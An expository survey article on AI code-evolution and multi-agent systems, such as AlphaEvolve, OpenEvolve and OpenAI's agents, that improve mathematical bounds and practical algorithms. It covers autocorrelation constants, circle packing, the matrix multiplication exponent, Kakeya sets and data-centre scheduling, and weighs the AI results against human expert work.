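max over *t* of ∫ *f*(*t* − *x*) *f*(*x*) d*x* ≥ *C* (∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*)²

for every non-negative function *f* on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. The answer helps determine how many whole numbers up to *n* a set can contain if no number is the sum of two members in too many ways.

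Any single function gives an upper bound on *C*. If *f* equals 1 on the whole interval, its area is 1/2 and the left side peaks at 1/2, so *C* can be at most (1/2)/(1/4) = 2. A curve that rises steeply at one end gives π/2 ≈ 1.571, which mathematicians once conjectured to be the value of *C*. Step functions, which are constant on each of many short intervals, can beat π/2, and ten steps are enough. In 2010 Máté Matolcsi and Carlos Vinuesa published a step function that gave 1.50992.

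AlphaEvolve first improved this record in May 2025. It improved it further after Georgiev and colleagues gave it Matolcsi and Vinuesa's technique, which picks a promising direction in which to change the function and then moves the best distance in that direction. Two newer systems then improved the record again: the one introduced in *ThetaEvolve* (2025), and TTT-Discover, introduced in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026). Both train the language model during the search.

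| Date | Upper bound on *C* | Found by | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1.50992 | Matolcsi and Vinuesa | numerical search designed by hand |
| May 2025 | 1.5053 | AlphaEvolve | evolved search programs |
| November 2025 | 1.50317 | AlphaEvolve | the same, with the hint; 600 steps |
| November 2025 | 1.50314 | ThetaEvolve | refinement of AlphaEvolve's function |
| January 2026 | 1.50286 | TTT-Discover | model trained during the search; 30,000 steps |

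The table of constants gave 1.502862 in June 2026, the same as TTT-Discover's value to five decimal places.

The 2010 record had stood for 15 years, but few people seem to have recently tried to break it with much computing power, since a cheap model could beat it for a few dollars in Georgiev and colleagues' cost tests. However, Davis later tried a range of other optimisation methods on the problem and couldn't beat AlphaEvolve's value of 1.5032. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that this may be because the best functions are so irregular.

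Together, these searches have lowered the upper bound by about 0.5%. Lower bounds are harder to prove because they need an argument that covers every function. The best lower bound had been 1.28 since 2017. *Grokability in five inequalities* (2026) reports a slightly better one, which the language model Grok produced from a single request to tighten an inequality in the earlier proof. The table lists it as 1.2802, along with an unverified claim of 1.292. Without that claim, the gap between the two bounds has shrunk from 0.230 to 0.223, so the value of *C* is still almost as uncertain as in 2010.

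### Records that people took back

Ordinary numerical methods overtook AlphaEvolve within weeks on a closely related problem, the second autocorrelation inequality. It concerns how closely the curve traced by the left side of the first inequality, as *t* varies, can resemble a block with a flat top. The score is the integral of the curve's square, divided by the product of the curve's peak and area, so a perfect block would score 1. Matolcsi and Vinuesa had reached 0.88922 with 20 steps, and AlphaEvolve raised this to 0.8962 with 50.

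In June 2025 Boyer and Li reached 0.901564 with 575 steps, using a gradient method, which repeatedly moves all the step heights in the direction that raises the score fastest. They published the heights and a few lines of code for checking them with their paper, *An improved example for an autoconvolution inequality* (2025). Jaech and Joseph then used their own gradient search to reach 0.926529 with 559 steps in *Further Improvements to the Lower Bound for an Autoconvolution Inequality* (2025). They raised this to 0.94136 by dividing each step into four and optimising again.

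AlphaEvolve retook the record in November 2025 with a 50,000-step function that scored 0.9610. TTT-Discover scored lower, at 0.959. Together AI, a cloud computing company, then had AI agents improve the best earlier function with a gradient method on 100,000 points. The company's repository, *Improved Lower Bound on the Second Autocorrelation Inequality*, gives their score as 0.961206. It also mentions a score of 0.96258, which the team behind another system, ImprovEvolve, reported in February 2026. That team hadn't released its function, so outsiders couldn't check the figure.

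Much of this progress came from using more steps. A function with 50 steps can't follow a very jagged shape, so AlphaEvolve's first result may have fallen short partly because it used so few. Still, its first record was well below what a person could reach with a standard method.

A problem about sums and differences of sets went the same way. For two sets of whole numbers *A* and *B*, let *A* + *B* be the set of all sums *a* + *b*, and *A* − *B* the set of all differences *a* − *b*. Write |*A*| for the number of members of *A*. The problem is to find the largest exponent θ for which there are arbitrarily large sets with

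|*A* + *B*| ≤ *K*|*A*| and |*A* − *B*| ≥ *c*|*A* + *B*|^θ,

where *K* and *c* are constants. In other words, it asks how far the differences can outnumber the sums when there are few sums.

In 2007 Katalin Gyarmati, François Hennecart and Imre Ruzsa proved that θ is at most 4/3. They also showed that any finite set *U* of non-negative whole numbers that contains 0 gives a lower bound:

θ ≥ 1 + log(|*U* − *U*| / |*U* + *U*|) / log(2 max(*U*) + 1).

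For example, *U* = {0, 1, 3} has six different sums and seven different differences, so θ is at least 1 + log(7/6)/log 7 ≈ 1.079. A much larger set raised this lower bound to 1.14465, which remained the record for 18 years.

On 14 May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a set of 54,265 numbers that gave a bound of 1.1584. Before the end of the month, *Sums and differences of sets (improvement over AlphaEvolve)* (Gerbicz, 2025) raised the bound to 1.173050 with a set of more than 10^43546 members. The set is too large to list, so Gerbicz defined it by a rule and calculated the bound with a free software library for large numbers. *Sums and differences of sets* (Zheng, 2025) then raised the bound to 1.173077 by letting sets of this kind grow without limit.

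Gerbicz improved on AlphaEvolve's result by slightly more than AlphaEvolve had improved on the 2007 record. His improvement depended on choosing a family of sets whose sizes he could calculate without listing their elements. AlphaEvolve was at a disadvantage if it had to produce a set small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

The table of constants lists a further small improvement, to 1.1740744, by S. Griego in May 2026. By September an AI system held the record again. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, give 1.21 as the best published value and credit it to Hyra, a research agent built by the Chinese company Tencent. This approach has limited room left, because no set *U* can give more than 1.25 through the 2007 formula, according to the table's page on the problem, *The Gyamarti-Hennecart-Ruzsa sum-difference constant*.

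### Touching spheres and packed circles

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions, but it is unknown in 11 dimensions. In 2022, Mikhail Ganzhinov found an 11-dimensional arrangement of 592 spheres by looking for highly symmetric arrangements. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 in May 2025.

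Circle-packing records can improve by any amount, however small, and successive gains in the record for 26 circles have shrunk. Novikov and colleagues took 2.6340 as the previous best sum of radii, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.635863. ShinkaEvolve passed that within months, and ThetaEvolve reached 2.6359830774 in November 2025. Packomania, the standard online list of records, still showed a lower value on 24 July 2026.

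In September 2026 Beck and colleagues reported a packing with a sum of 2.635983084918, which they call a new record among published methods. It agrees to all 12 decimal places with the value that Packomania had already listed in August. Their search stored one program rather than a population. It used a fairly small language model to generate 512 rewrites of the program at a time, and replaced the program whenever a rewrite did at least as well. The best packing appeared after 14 rounds, in under five hours on eight processors. Its sum is only about 0.005% larger than that of AlphaEvolve's packing, and several methods now produce almost the same value. This may well be the maximum, although nobody has proved it.

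Larger numbers of circles had received much less attention. The ten records in Sander's September 2026 paper are for numbers between 101 and 114, and they improve on the old ones by 2.4% to 5.4%, far more than the improvements for 26 circles. The gains were so large because the old records were weak. The old packing of 101 circles had radii summing to 5.1638, while those for 102, 103, 105 and 106 circles all had smaller sums. Adding tiny circles in the gaps of the 101-circle packing would have beaten all four. For 102 circles, the old record of 5.0552 was only slightly above the 5.0414 given by a ten-by-ten grid of equal circles with two small ones in the gaps.

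The starting program had already beaten all ten records, so the language model had less to do than the $28 in the paper's title suggests. The ten sums eventually rose by 2.59 in total. The evolutionary cycles added only about 0.59 across all 12 circle counts, so the starting program accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gain. Earlier AI searches had already worked on the other two counts, 26 and 32, and Sander's system equalled those records or came within a millionth of them, but didn't beat them.

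## Does it find new ideas, or better settings of known ones?

A record-setting packing or step function usually improves on objects that mathematicians already knew how to look for. It is harder to tell whether a search has produced a new idea. The exponent of matrix multiplication is a useful test case because AlphaEvolve, conventional numerical methods and an OpenAI reasoning model all lowered the best upper bound on it between August and October 2026.

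### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The exponent ω describes how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two *n*×*n* matrices grows with *n*. It is the smallest number such that, for any ε > 0, some method needs at most a constant times *n*^(ω+ε) operations. The textbook method shows that ω is at most 3, and ω can't be less than 2 because the answer has *n*² entries. The best upper bounds on ω are much lower than those from Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method.

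According to *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, by Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), every improvement in the previous 40 years relied on a technique called the laser method. It starts with a cheap computation that isn't itself a matrix product, combines many copies of it, and sets some of the inputs to zero so that the rest splits into separate matrix products. Suppose the whole computation costs 2^*C* multiplications and leaves 2^*E* separate products of matrices with 2^*M* rows and columns. Then

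ω ≤ (*C* − *E*)/*M*.

Strassen's method fits the same formula. It uses seven multiplications to compute one product of 2×2 matrices, so *C* = log₂ 7, *E* = 0 and *M* = 1, which gives an exponent of 2.807.

The modern version of the laser method requires choosing thousands of proportions that determine which pieces to keep. Any valid choice proves a bound, and a better choice proves a lower bound than before. So mathematicians had already turned part of the problem into a score, which code evolution needs.

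Dupont and colleagues first extended the calculation by one level, which raised the number of adjustable values from about 25,000 to nearly 7 million. They replaced the earlier optimiser with a gradient method that could run on graphics chips. This alone lowered the bound from 2.371339 by about 0.000097. They then had AlphaEvolve rewrite the optimisation program. Each candidate ran for about five hours on one chip, starting from the best solution its parent program had found, and its score was the bound it reached. The final bound was 2.371177, a total reduction of 0.000162.

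About 60% of the gain came before Dupont and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, and about 40% came after. Some of that 40% may come from running longer rather than from better code, because each candidate continued its parent's computation. They don't report how far the original program would have got with the same extra time. They also don't describe what AlphaEvolve changed, so readers can't tell whether the new program contains an interesting idea about optimisation. It contains no new idea about matrix multiplication, because the formula for the bound didn't change.

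In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) reached a bound of 2.37115924 within the same framework. Zadeh used symmetries to make many of the adjustable values equal, which left 212,820 to set independently. Some of these affect the bound so weakly that an ordinary optimiser hardly moves them, so Zadeh rescaled them to give them larger steps. The bound also depends on the smallest of three quantities at each of three stages, so raising one doesn't help if another stays low. Zadeh added a separate correction to keep the three in balance. Zadeh describes the individual tools as established. So a well-designed conventional search beat the program that AlphaEvolve had refined, though only by another 0.000018.

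Dupont and colleagues call their improvement comparable in size to most of those since 1990. Going by the earlier bounds listed in Zadeh's paper, it is larger than two of the seven improvements between 1990 and 2025 and smaller than the other five. Dupont and colleagues expected further modest gains from this approach, but wrote that a larger gain would likely need new mathematical ideas.

### A proof from polynomial multiplication

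A much larger improvement had arrived by the time Zadeh's paper appeared. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) says that OpenAI reported a bound of 2.258 in late September and one of 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that ω can't be any lower, so ω is exactly 9/4, not 2 as many researchers had expected.

The upper bound starts from a way to multiply polynomials using fewer multiplications, and it doesn't use the laser method. If *f* has *a* coefficients and *g* has *b*, the textbook method takes *ab* multiplications. But the product *fg* has only *a* + *b* − 1 coefficients, so its values at *a* + *b* − 1 points determine it. Finding each value takes one multiplication, of *f*'s value at that point by *g*'s. For two polynomials with five coefficients each, that is 9 multiplications instead of 25.

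Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, explain how to turn this saving into one for matrices. Two of the steps are trades, in which one set of products provides the means to compute another:

- Two products of *f* with polynomials of *b* coefficients can be exchanged for one product of *f* with *b* + 1 coefficients and one with *b* − 1.
- One product of *f* with a polynomial of 3*b* + *a* − 1 coefficients can be exchanged for three products with *b* coefficients. The lowest and highest coefficients of the long polynomial provide two of them. The third, which fits in between, is a rearranged kind of product in which an input and the output swap roles.

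Suppose *f* has five coefficients and there are many products of *f* with other five-coefficient polynomials. Repeating the first trade turns almost every three of them into two products of *f* with seven-coefficient polynomials and one product of *f* with a single coefficient. Since 7 = 3×1 + 5 − 1, the second trade turns each seven-coefficient product into three single-coefficient ones, so the original three products become seven. Each of the seven is a very simple matrix product, such as a list of five numbers times one number.

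Amanov and colleagues then combine these small products into large square ones. With the numbers above, their construction multiplies matrices that are 5 × 7/3 ≈ 11.7 times as wide, using 9³ = 729 of the original products. That gives ω ≤ log 729 / log 11.7 ≈ 2.68, which improves on Strassen's 2.807. More elaborate combinations of the trades lower the bound to 9/4. Amanov and colleagues also proved that 9/4 is the lowest bound these ingredients can give, and a month later OpenAI proved that no other method can improve on it.

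The table compares the sizes of the steps.

| Date | Bound on ω | Reduction from the row above | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2.375477 | – | laser method |
| 2010–2025 | 2.371339 | 0.004138 | seven refinements of the laser method |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 0.000162 | Dupont and colleagues: gradient method, then AlphaEvolve |
| October 2026 | 2.371159 | 0.000018 | Zadeh: structured numerical optimisation |
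| October 2026 | 2.25 | 0.121159 | OpenAI's model: polynomial multiplication |

OpenAI's reduction is about 28 times as large as all the others since 1990 combined. The true value is now known, and Dupont and colleagues closed about 0.13% of the remaining gap to it, while AlphaEvolve closed about 0.05%. The practical effect of all these results is still small or unknown, because the exponent leaves out constant factors, which may be enormous.

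Independent mathematicians have confirmed the upper bound and improved on the proof. OpenAI's argument covered the complex numbers and showed that fast methods exist, but it did not construct one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit recursive algorithm for matrices of whole numbers that repeatedly applies the three-for-one trade. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also gives an explicit algorithm. Amanov and colleagues extended the bound to every field, meaning any number system where division works as usual. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) does the same with a simpler argument.

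The same ideas led to further results. Amanov and colleagues show that an *n*²×*n* matrix can be multiplied by an *n*×*n*² matrix in about *n*⁴ operations, which is nearly optimal because the answer has *n*⁴ entries. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) cites several more papers, which appeared within weeks, on rectangular matrices and related problems.

The proof of the lower bound is longer, at 111 pages. Maier explains that it starts by supposing that some method beats 9/4. Such a method would allow repeated compression of networks that test whether the words in a list are all different. Companion papers prove a limit on how small these networks can get, and the compression would eventually shrink them past that limit.

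OpenAI also formalised this result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean theorem is that the exponent equals 9/4 over every field for programs that add, subtract and multiply. Unlike the written proof, it doesn't cover programs that divide, but this matters little for the exponent because Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't help over infinite fields. It also leaves out the written paper's bound for each fixed size, that *n*×*n* matrices need at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions.

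OpenAI has disclosed much less about how its model found these proofs. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company attributed the upper bound to an unnamed internal model. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) says OpenAI released shortened records of the model's reasoning for some of its manuscripts. These disclosures don't show whether the model worked alone or in a group, how many attempts failed, or whether anything like an evolutionary search took place.

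The proof itself is easier to judge. Amanov and colleagues write that it uses "new ideas", but several of its parts are old. Fast polynomial multiplication is standard, and the theory OpenAI used to compare the different kinds of product comes from Strassen's work in the 1980s. Doğan and colleagues single out a rule for separating products that share a factor, as all the products with *f* above do. Xie also lists an inequality about such shared factors among the possible new tools in OpenAI's release.

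Xie's survey used an AI system to read 38 of the 372 groups of related manuscripts in that release and look for precedents. Its judgements of novelty are provisional. The survey found new lemmas and constructions, but no new theory on the scale of those that have reshaped fields. It repeatedly found known methods applied where nobody seemed to have used them before. By that standard, even very large advances can consist mostly of known ideas.

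### Kakeya and Nikodym sets

Code evolution has also given mathematicians material to build on. The clearest cases come from Georgiev and colleagues' search for Kakeya and Nikodym sets in generalizer mode, which looks for a program that works for many sizes. A short program of this kind can contain a rule that people can read, unlike a list of 30,000 step heights.

In three dimensions, one of the programs builds a Kakeya set with exactly

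*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

points, for every prime *p* that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points in the space. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms and a remainder of at most some multiple of *p*, so the gain is in the smallest term. Deep Think, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in ordinary language, worked out the formula and proved it. A third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean.

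In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof explained the size of the error term by revealing a connection to elliptic curves, a central subject in number theory. The proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand. They also found that, after a simple change of coordinates, the new set was identical to the best published one except within a three-dimensional slice of the space, where the two were still similar.

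AlphaEvolve had therefore largely rediscovered a known construction and adjusted part of it. The researchers had not given it the earlier paper, although that paper may have been in the language model's training data. They think ordinary numerical experiments might have led to the same set, but only after a lot of trial and error.

The Nikodym sets had a more interesting outcome. In three dimensions, the aim is to remove as many points as possible from a space of *q*³ points, while making sure that every point still has a line through it whose other points all remain. Tao (2025), in *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields*, describes what each system and person contributed:

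1. AlphaEvolve removed eight curved surfaces of about *q*² points each, which suggested that sets of about *q*³ − 8*q*² points exist.
2. Deep Think increased the number of surfaces with *q*. Its argument suggested that about 2*q*² log *q* points could go, but it acknowledged that this wasn't a rigorous proof.
3. On reading the argument, the human researchers noticed that removing the same number of points at random works just as well, and is easy to prove.
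4. They then saw that removing only quadratic surfaces, the simplest curved kind, might do better than random removal.

The last step depends on a short calculation. About *q*² lines pass through each point. If a typical line misses a surface with probability δ, it misses *k* surfaces with probability about δ^*k*. At least one line should miss all *k* surfaces if *q*²δ^*k* is greater than 1, so *k* can be as large as 2 log *q* / log(1/δ). For complicated surfaces, δ is close to 1/*e*, or 0.37, so *k* can be about 2 log *q*. For quadratic surfaces, δ is about 1/2, because a line meets the surface where a quadratic equation has a solution, and about half of these equations have none. So *k* can be about 2.89 log *q*.

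Deep Think found a flaw in this plan when the researchers asked it to reproduce the calculation. A line through a point *on* a quadratic surface usually meets the surface a second time, so the removed points would seldom have a suitable line. Tao fixed this by putting back a few random points and repairing the remaining failures one at a time. The final theorem allows the removal of about 2.44*q*² log *q* points, 22% more than random removal allows. The figure of 2.89 remains a conjecture.

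AlphaEvolve's construction was worse than a random set when *q* is large, so it would not have belonged in a table of records. It was still useful because it gave the human researchers the idea of removing surfaces, and they found a better way to do that. Tao writes that the computer-assisted work did not directly produce the theorem but was "instrumental" in finding it.

After a hint, AlphaEvolve found a Nikodym set in the plane, but the mathematician Ferdinand Ihringer pointed out that it was a special case of a known construction. For the arithmetic Kakeya problem, AlphaEvolve ran in search mode. Its programs were hard to follow, but they found objects clear enough to study, which inspired another paper by Tao.

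### Within reach of current mathematics?

These cases can test Georgiev and colleagues' judgement that AlphaEvolve is best at results already within reach of current mathematics. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of their results in a few months, whereas the team got comparable results in a day or two without being experts in many of the areas. The article also gives totals that the team's paper left out. Of the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best-known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on 8.

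The Kakeya sets fit this judgement well because they refine the small terms of a known formula. AlphaEvolve's work on ω also fits, because people had supplied the entire mathematical framework and Zadeh's result shows that a specialist could go further with ordinary tools.

The Nikodym sets are a less clear case. Random removal was certainly within reach, since its proof takes about a page, but the published bounds for spaces of this kind did not include it. The better theorem needed a new idea, which came from a person who had studied the output of two AI systems. The authors' judgement is about what AlphaEvolve can finish by itself, and this case shows that an unfinished suggestion can also be valuable.

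The proof that ω ≤ 9/4 also shows that "within reach" is hard to define. Pass's version, which he calls elementary, appeared less than three weeks after OpenAI's, so in one sense the result had long been within reach. But specialists had worked on the problem for decades without finding it. A result that needs no advanced theory can still be very hard to discover, because nobody knows which of many simple starting points will work.

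A more useful test is how much of the answer's form people had specified in advance. Dupont and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a formula whose value was the bound, and searching over its inputs could not have led to polynomial multiplication. Code evolution might still have contributed to such a proof, because the three-for-one trade is an exact identity and a program could have searched for identities like it. But someone would first have had to suspect that such identities were worth looking for.

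### Are groups of agents a population?

Some recent systems solve problems with many reasoning agents, which are language models that can use tools and work for long periods. These systems resemble code evolution to some extent because they pursue many lines of work at once and build on the promising ones. How closely they resemble it depends on what the agents share, who selects what is shared, and whether anything scores it.

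The largest example with a public description is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A famous open question was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved in September 2026 that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the main steps:

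- OpenAI divided the agents into groups and gave different groups different versions of the problem. Some tried to prove that breakdown is impossible, and others that it can happen. Agents could send messages within their own group.
- Nearly 100 agents worked on an easier problem, the same question for a fluid without viscosity or an outside force. They solved it in about 50 hours.
- OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the problems they were trying. They moved agents over from the others and gave them the solution to the easier problem.
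- Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and put these into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such prompts.

That group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars" and covers a dispute over credit.

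The separate groups resemble the islands in FunSearch, and the shared insights resemble programs that migrate between islands. The solution to the easier problem also served as a parent, since later work started from it. But people decided which problem should get more agents, and neither they nor the agents had an evaluator that could meaningfully score a partial proof. Lean can confirm that a complete proof is correct, but it can't determine which of two incomplete proofs is closer to success.

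OpenAI's account doesn't include a comparison with fewer agents, or with agents that couldn't communicate. The company also switched to a further-trained version of its model partway through. The number of agents, their communication and the extra training may all have helped, but nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

Station, which Stephen Chung and two co-authors introduced in August 2026, is much smaller and has no central coordinator. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), a later paper on the system, describes a typical setup of six agents running on different language models. At each time step, every agent receives new information and responds. The agents choose their own research directions, run experiments, send messages, and write papers for an internal library that the others can read. As in human science, an idea survives if others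 decide to build on it.

| | AlphaEvolve | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run | Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is shared | programs and their scores | messages within groups, and insights collected across them | messages and internal papers |
| Who selects | a fixed sampling rule | the agents, and OpenAI's researchers using Codex | each agent for itself |
| What is scored | every candidate | no partial work; Lean checks the finished proof | constructions, where the problem defines a score |

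*Descubrimiento matemático autónomo con agentes IA* (Blanco, 2026) says that Station's developers tried the system on 12 of the construction problems that AlphaEvolve had attempted and on two further case studies. They reported results that were new to the literature on five problems, including an infinite family of finite-field Kakeya sets and new arrangements of 604 spheres for the kissing problem in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve had found 593. The agents also proved theorems that explain why some of the constructions work, a task that Georgiev and colleagues had to pass to other systems or do themselves.

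Qiushi Engine, a related system, went further on kissing numbers. In *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report new lower bounds in 19 dimensions between 25 and 55. They distinguish their approach from optimisation within a fixed formulation because their agents also looked for new ways to represent the problem. They reduced each result to an explicit argument that others can check.

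These groups are populations in a broad sense, since they hold many ideas at once and develop some of them further. But they lack code evolution's defining feature, automatic selection by an evaluator's score. Without it, they can change the question or the form of the answer, which AlphaEvolve could not do with ω, but their successes provide little evidence about whether evolutionary selection works. Station's results on AlphaEvolve's problems come closest to a direct comparison, but they appeared more than a year after AlphaEvolve's first results, and language models had improved a great deal in the meantime.

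## Has it beaten experts on problems scored by measurement?

Most practical uses of code evolution produce no certificate, so people have to measure results such as how fast a program runs or how accurate its forecasts are. The size of the gain depends on what they compare it with, which is often just the program already in use. Some researchers compare with a published method instead, and in a few cases a system has competed against people working on the same problem at the same time.

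### Google's data centres and customers

According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve found a rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. They report that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. By May 2025 Google had used the rule for over a year, so the figure describes software in daily use. The figure compares the rule with Google's earlier practice, and only Google can check it.

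AlphaEvolve also rewrote kernels, which are small programs that do the heaviest calculations on AI chips. It made a matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. These figures are consistent if the kernel had taken up about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up another kernel, FlashAttention, by up to 32.5% by editing low-level instructions. Engineers rarely edit these instructions because compilers already optimise them, so there was probably no expert version to beat.

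A year later Novikov and colleagues reported further results, including one on DeepConsensus, a Google model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing. After AlphaEvolve modified the model, scientists using it made 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants. A director at PacBio, whose sequencing machines use the model, praised the gain in accuracy, but the baseline was still the previous version of DeepConsensus.

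The power-grid result has a similar limitation. The task is to decide how much each power station should produce so that the grid meets demand cheaply without breaking any physical limits. Google had trained a neural network to propose solutions, but only 14% of them were feasible. AlphaEvolve raised this to over 88%, which greatly reduced the need for resource-intensive corrections. This is a large improvement on a weak starting point, but it doesn't show that the network beats the conventional software that grid engineers use.

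In one of Google's examples, AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in a computer's fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. Google doesn't say how many people worked on the task or what tools they had.

Since July 2026, any Google Cloud customer has been able to use AlphaEvolve. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, collect reports from early users:

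- FM Logistic improved its warehouse routes by 10.4% over a version it describes as already highly optimised.
- Coolblue, an online shop, cut the error of its demand forecasts by more than 5% after 200 iterations.
- Klarna, a payments company, doubled the throughput of a training pipeline after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 programs.
- WPP, an advertising company, gained 5–10% in prediction accuracy, where its own staff's manual work had gained about 1%.

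WPP's report comes closest to a comparison with experts, though it omits how many hours each side spent. All of these results are success stories from a product announcement, so they don't show how often AlphaEvolve fails. Other companies can now run the tool on their own problems, but they can't repeat these results without the customers' data and old programs.

### Published algorithms for computer systems

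Academic researchers have made comparisons that are easier to check. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used OpenEvolve on 11 problems in making computer systems faster or cheaper. Several had a published human solution from a leading conference. Each search cost at most $20 and took at most 12 hours, after the researchers had spent a few hours to a few days setting it up.

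One problem was to finish a computing job by a deadline at the lowest cost. Cloud companies rent out spare machines at discounts of 60–90%, but can take them back at any moment, and every switch to another machine wastes time. The best published rule, from a paper that won an award in 2024, tracks whether the job is on schedule. If the job is behind, the rule is to use any spare machine available, even one that the company will soon take back, so the job can lose much of its time to switching.

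OpenEvolve found a rule that waits if the cheap machines have recently been available only intermittently and there is time to spare. It saved 7% more than the published rule on average, and up to 16.7% more on individual workloads, while meeting every deadline. The change makes sense to a human reader, which is some reassurance that it isn't just a quirk of the simulator. However, the reported average includes the 30% of test workloads that the search had already used.

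Another problem was to spread work evenly across the chips that run a mixture-of-experts model, a language model made of many specialised parts. When demand shifts, a program has to rearrange the parts quickly. An open-source program from the Chinese company DeepSeek took 540 milliseconds, and a private one from an unnamed leading AI lab took 19.6 milliseconds. OpenEvolve's program took 3.7 milliseconds and balanced the work equally well. Because the lab's program wasn't public, the language model that wrote OpenEvolve's code had probably never seen it, but outsiders also can't rerun the comparison. The size of the gain is unclear too, because the paper reports a fivefold speedup in its text and a twofold one in its summary table.

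Not every search succeeded. OpenEvolve only matched the published cost of moving data between clouds, and it did worse than the existing method at compressing a model's weights. For scheduling database transactions as they arrive, it rediscovered the best published algorithm, but Cheng and colleagues suspect the language model had learned that algorithm in training. It did better when it could rearrange the whole batch in advance, though Cheng and colleagues knew of no published solution for that version.

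Different students had run these searches with different settings, so the group repeated the work more systematically in *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They ran three open-source systems on ten problems, three times each, with two language models and 100 iterations per run. The third system, GEPA, shows the model detailed records of how the parent program performed. The table gives the averages with GPT-5 for five of the problems.

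| Problem | Better score | Human | OpenEvolve | GEPA | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing faulty network measurements | higher | 0.822 | 0.930 | 0.916 | 0.923 |
| Placing AI models on chips | higher | 21.9 | 26.2 | 26.2 | 26.3 |
| Meeting deadlines on cheap machines | lower | 101.7 | 112.7 | 99.1 | 107.2 |
| Moving data between clouds | lower | 626 | 927 | 690 | 955 |
| Coordinating a team of AI agents | higher | 0.380 | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.271 |

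All three systems clearly beat the human solution on the first two problems and lost to it on the last two. On the deadline problem, OpenEvolve's average run cost more than the published rule, although its best program had saved 7%. GEPA did best on that problem, and with Gemini 3 it averaged 95.7, about 6% below the cost of the human solution.

In the follow-up, GEPA's program used an idea from an unexpected field, political science. It applied Hamilton's method, a way to divide seats in a legislature, to decide how many copies of each part of a mixture-of-experts model to make.

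Outsiders can repeat much of this work, since the three systems are open source and at least some of the simulators are public. But the searches built on the human experts' work, so the two did not compete from scratch. The experts had defined the problems and written several of the simulators, and one search started from their published algorithm. That algorithm reorders database tables so that a language model can process them more cheaply. OpenEvolve made a useful improvement to it, running about three times as fast with similar savings.

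### Methods for single-cell biology

Google has a separate system for writing scientific software, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). The preprint *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) first described it, and *Nature* published the final version on 19 May 2026.

ERA keeps all its programs in a tree, with each new program attached to the one it came from. It can return to any of them. At each step, it rewrites the program *u* with the highest value of

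*r*(*u*) + *c* × √*N* / (*T* × (1 + *V*(*u*))),

where *r*(*u*) depends on the program's rank by score, *T* is the number of programs, *V*(*u*) is one plus the number of programs descended from *u*, and *N* is the sum of all the *V* values. The first term favours high scorers, and the second favours programs that the search has rarely built on. The constant *c*, which Aygün and colleagues set to 1, controls the balance. Users can also put research ideas in the prompt, such as summaries of published methods.

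One test used single-cell data, which record gene activity in individual cells. Laboratories process samples differently, so biologists combining data from several of them must remove the resulting technical differences without erasing the biological ones. A public benchmark, OpenProblems, compares methods for doing this, using 13 measures of quality on six datasets totaling about 1.7 million cells. ERA searched for methods on a different dataset, so the benchmark was a held-out test.

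Aygün and colleagues gave ERA summaries of nine published methods and had it write its own version of each. Eight of the nine versions scored higher than the originals. The best one improved on the top published method by 14%. It combined two known methods, ComBat to remove broad differences between laboratories and then BBKNN to match similar cells. Adding the ComBat step to the original BBKNN also improved its score, which confirms that the combination helped, not just the quality of ERA's code.

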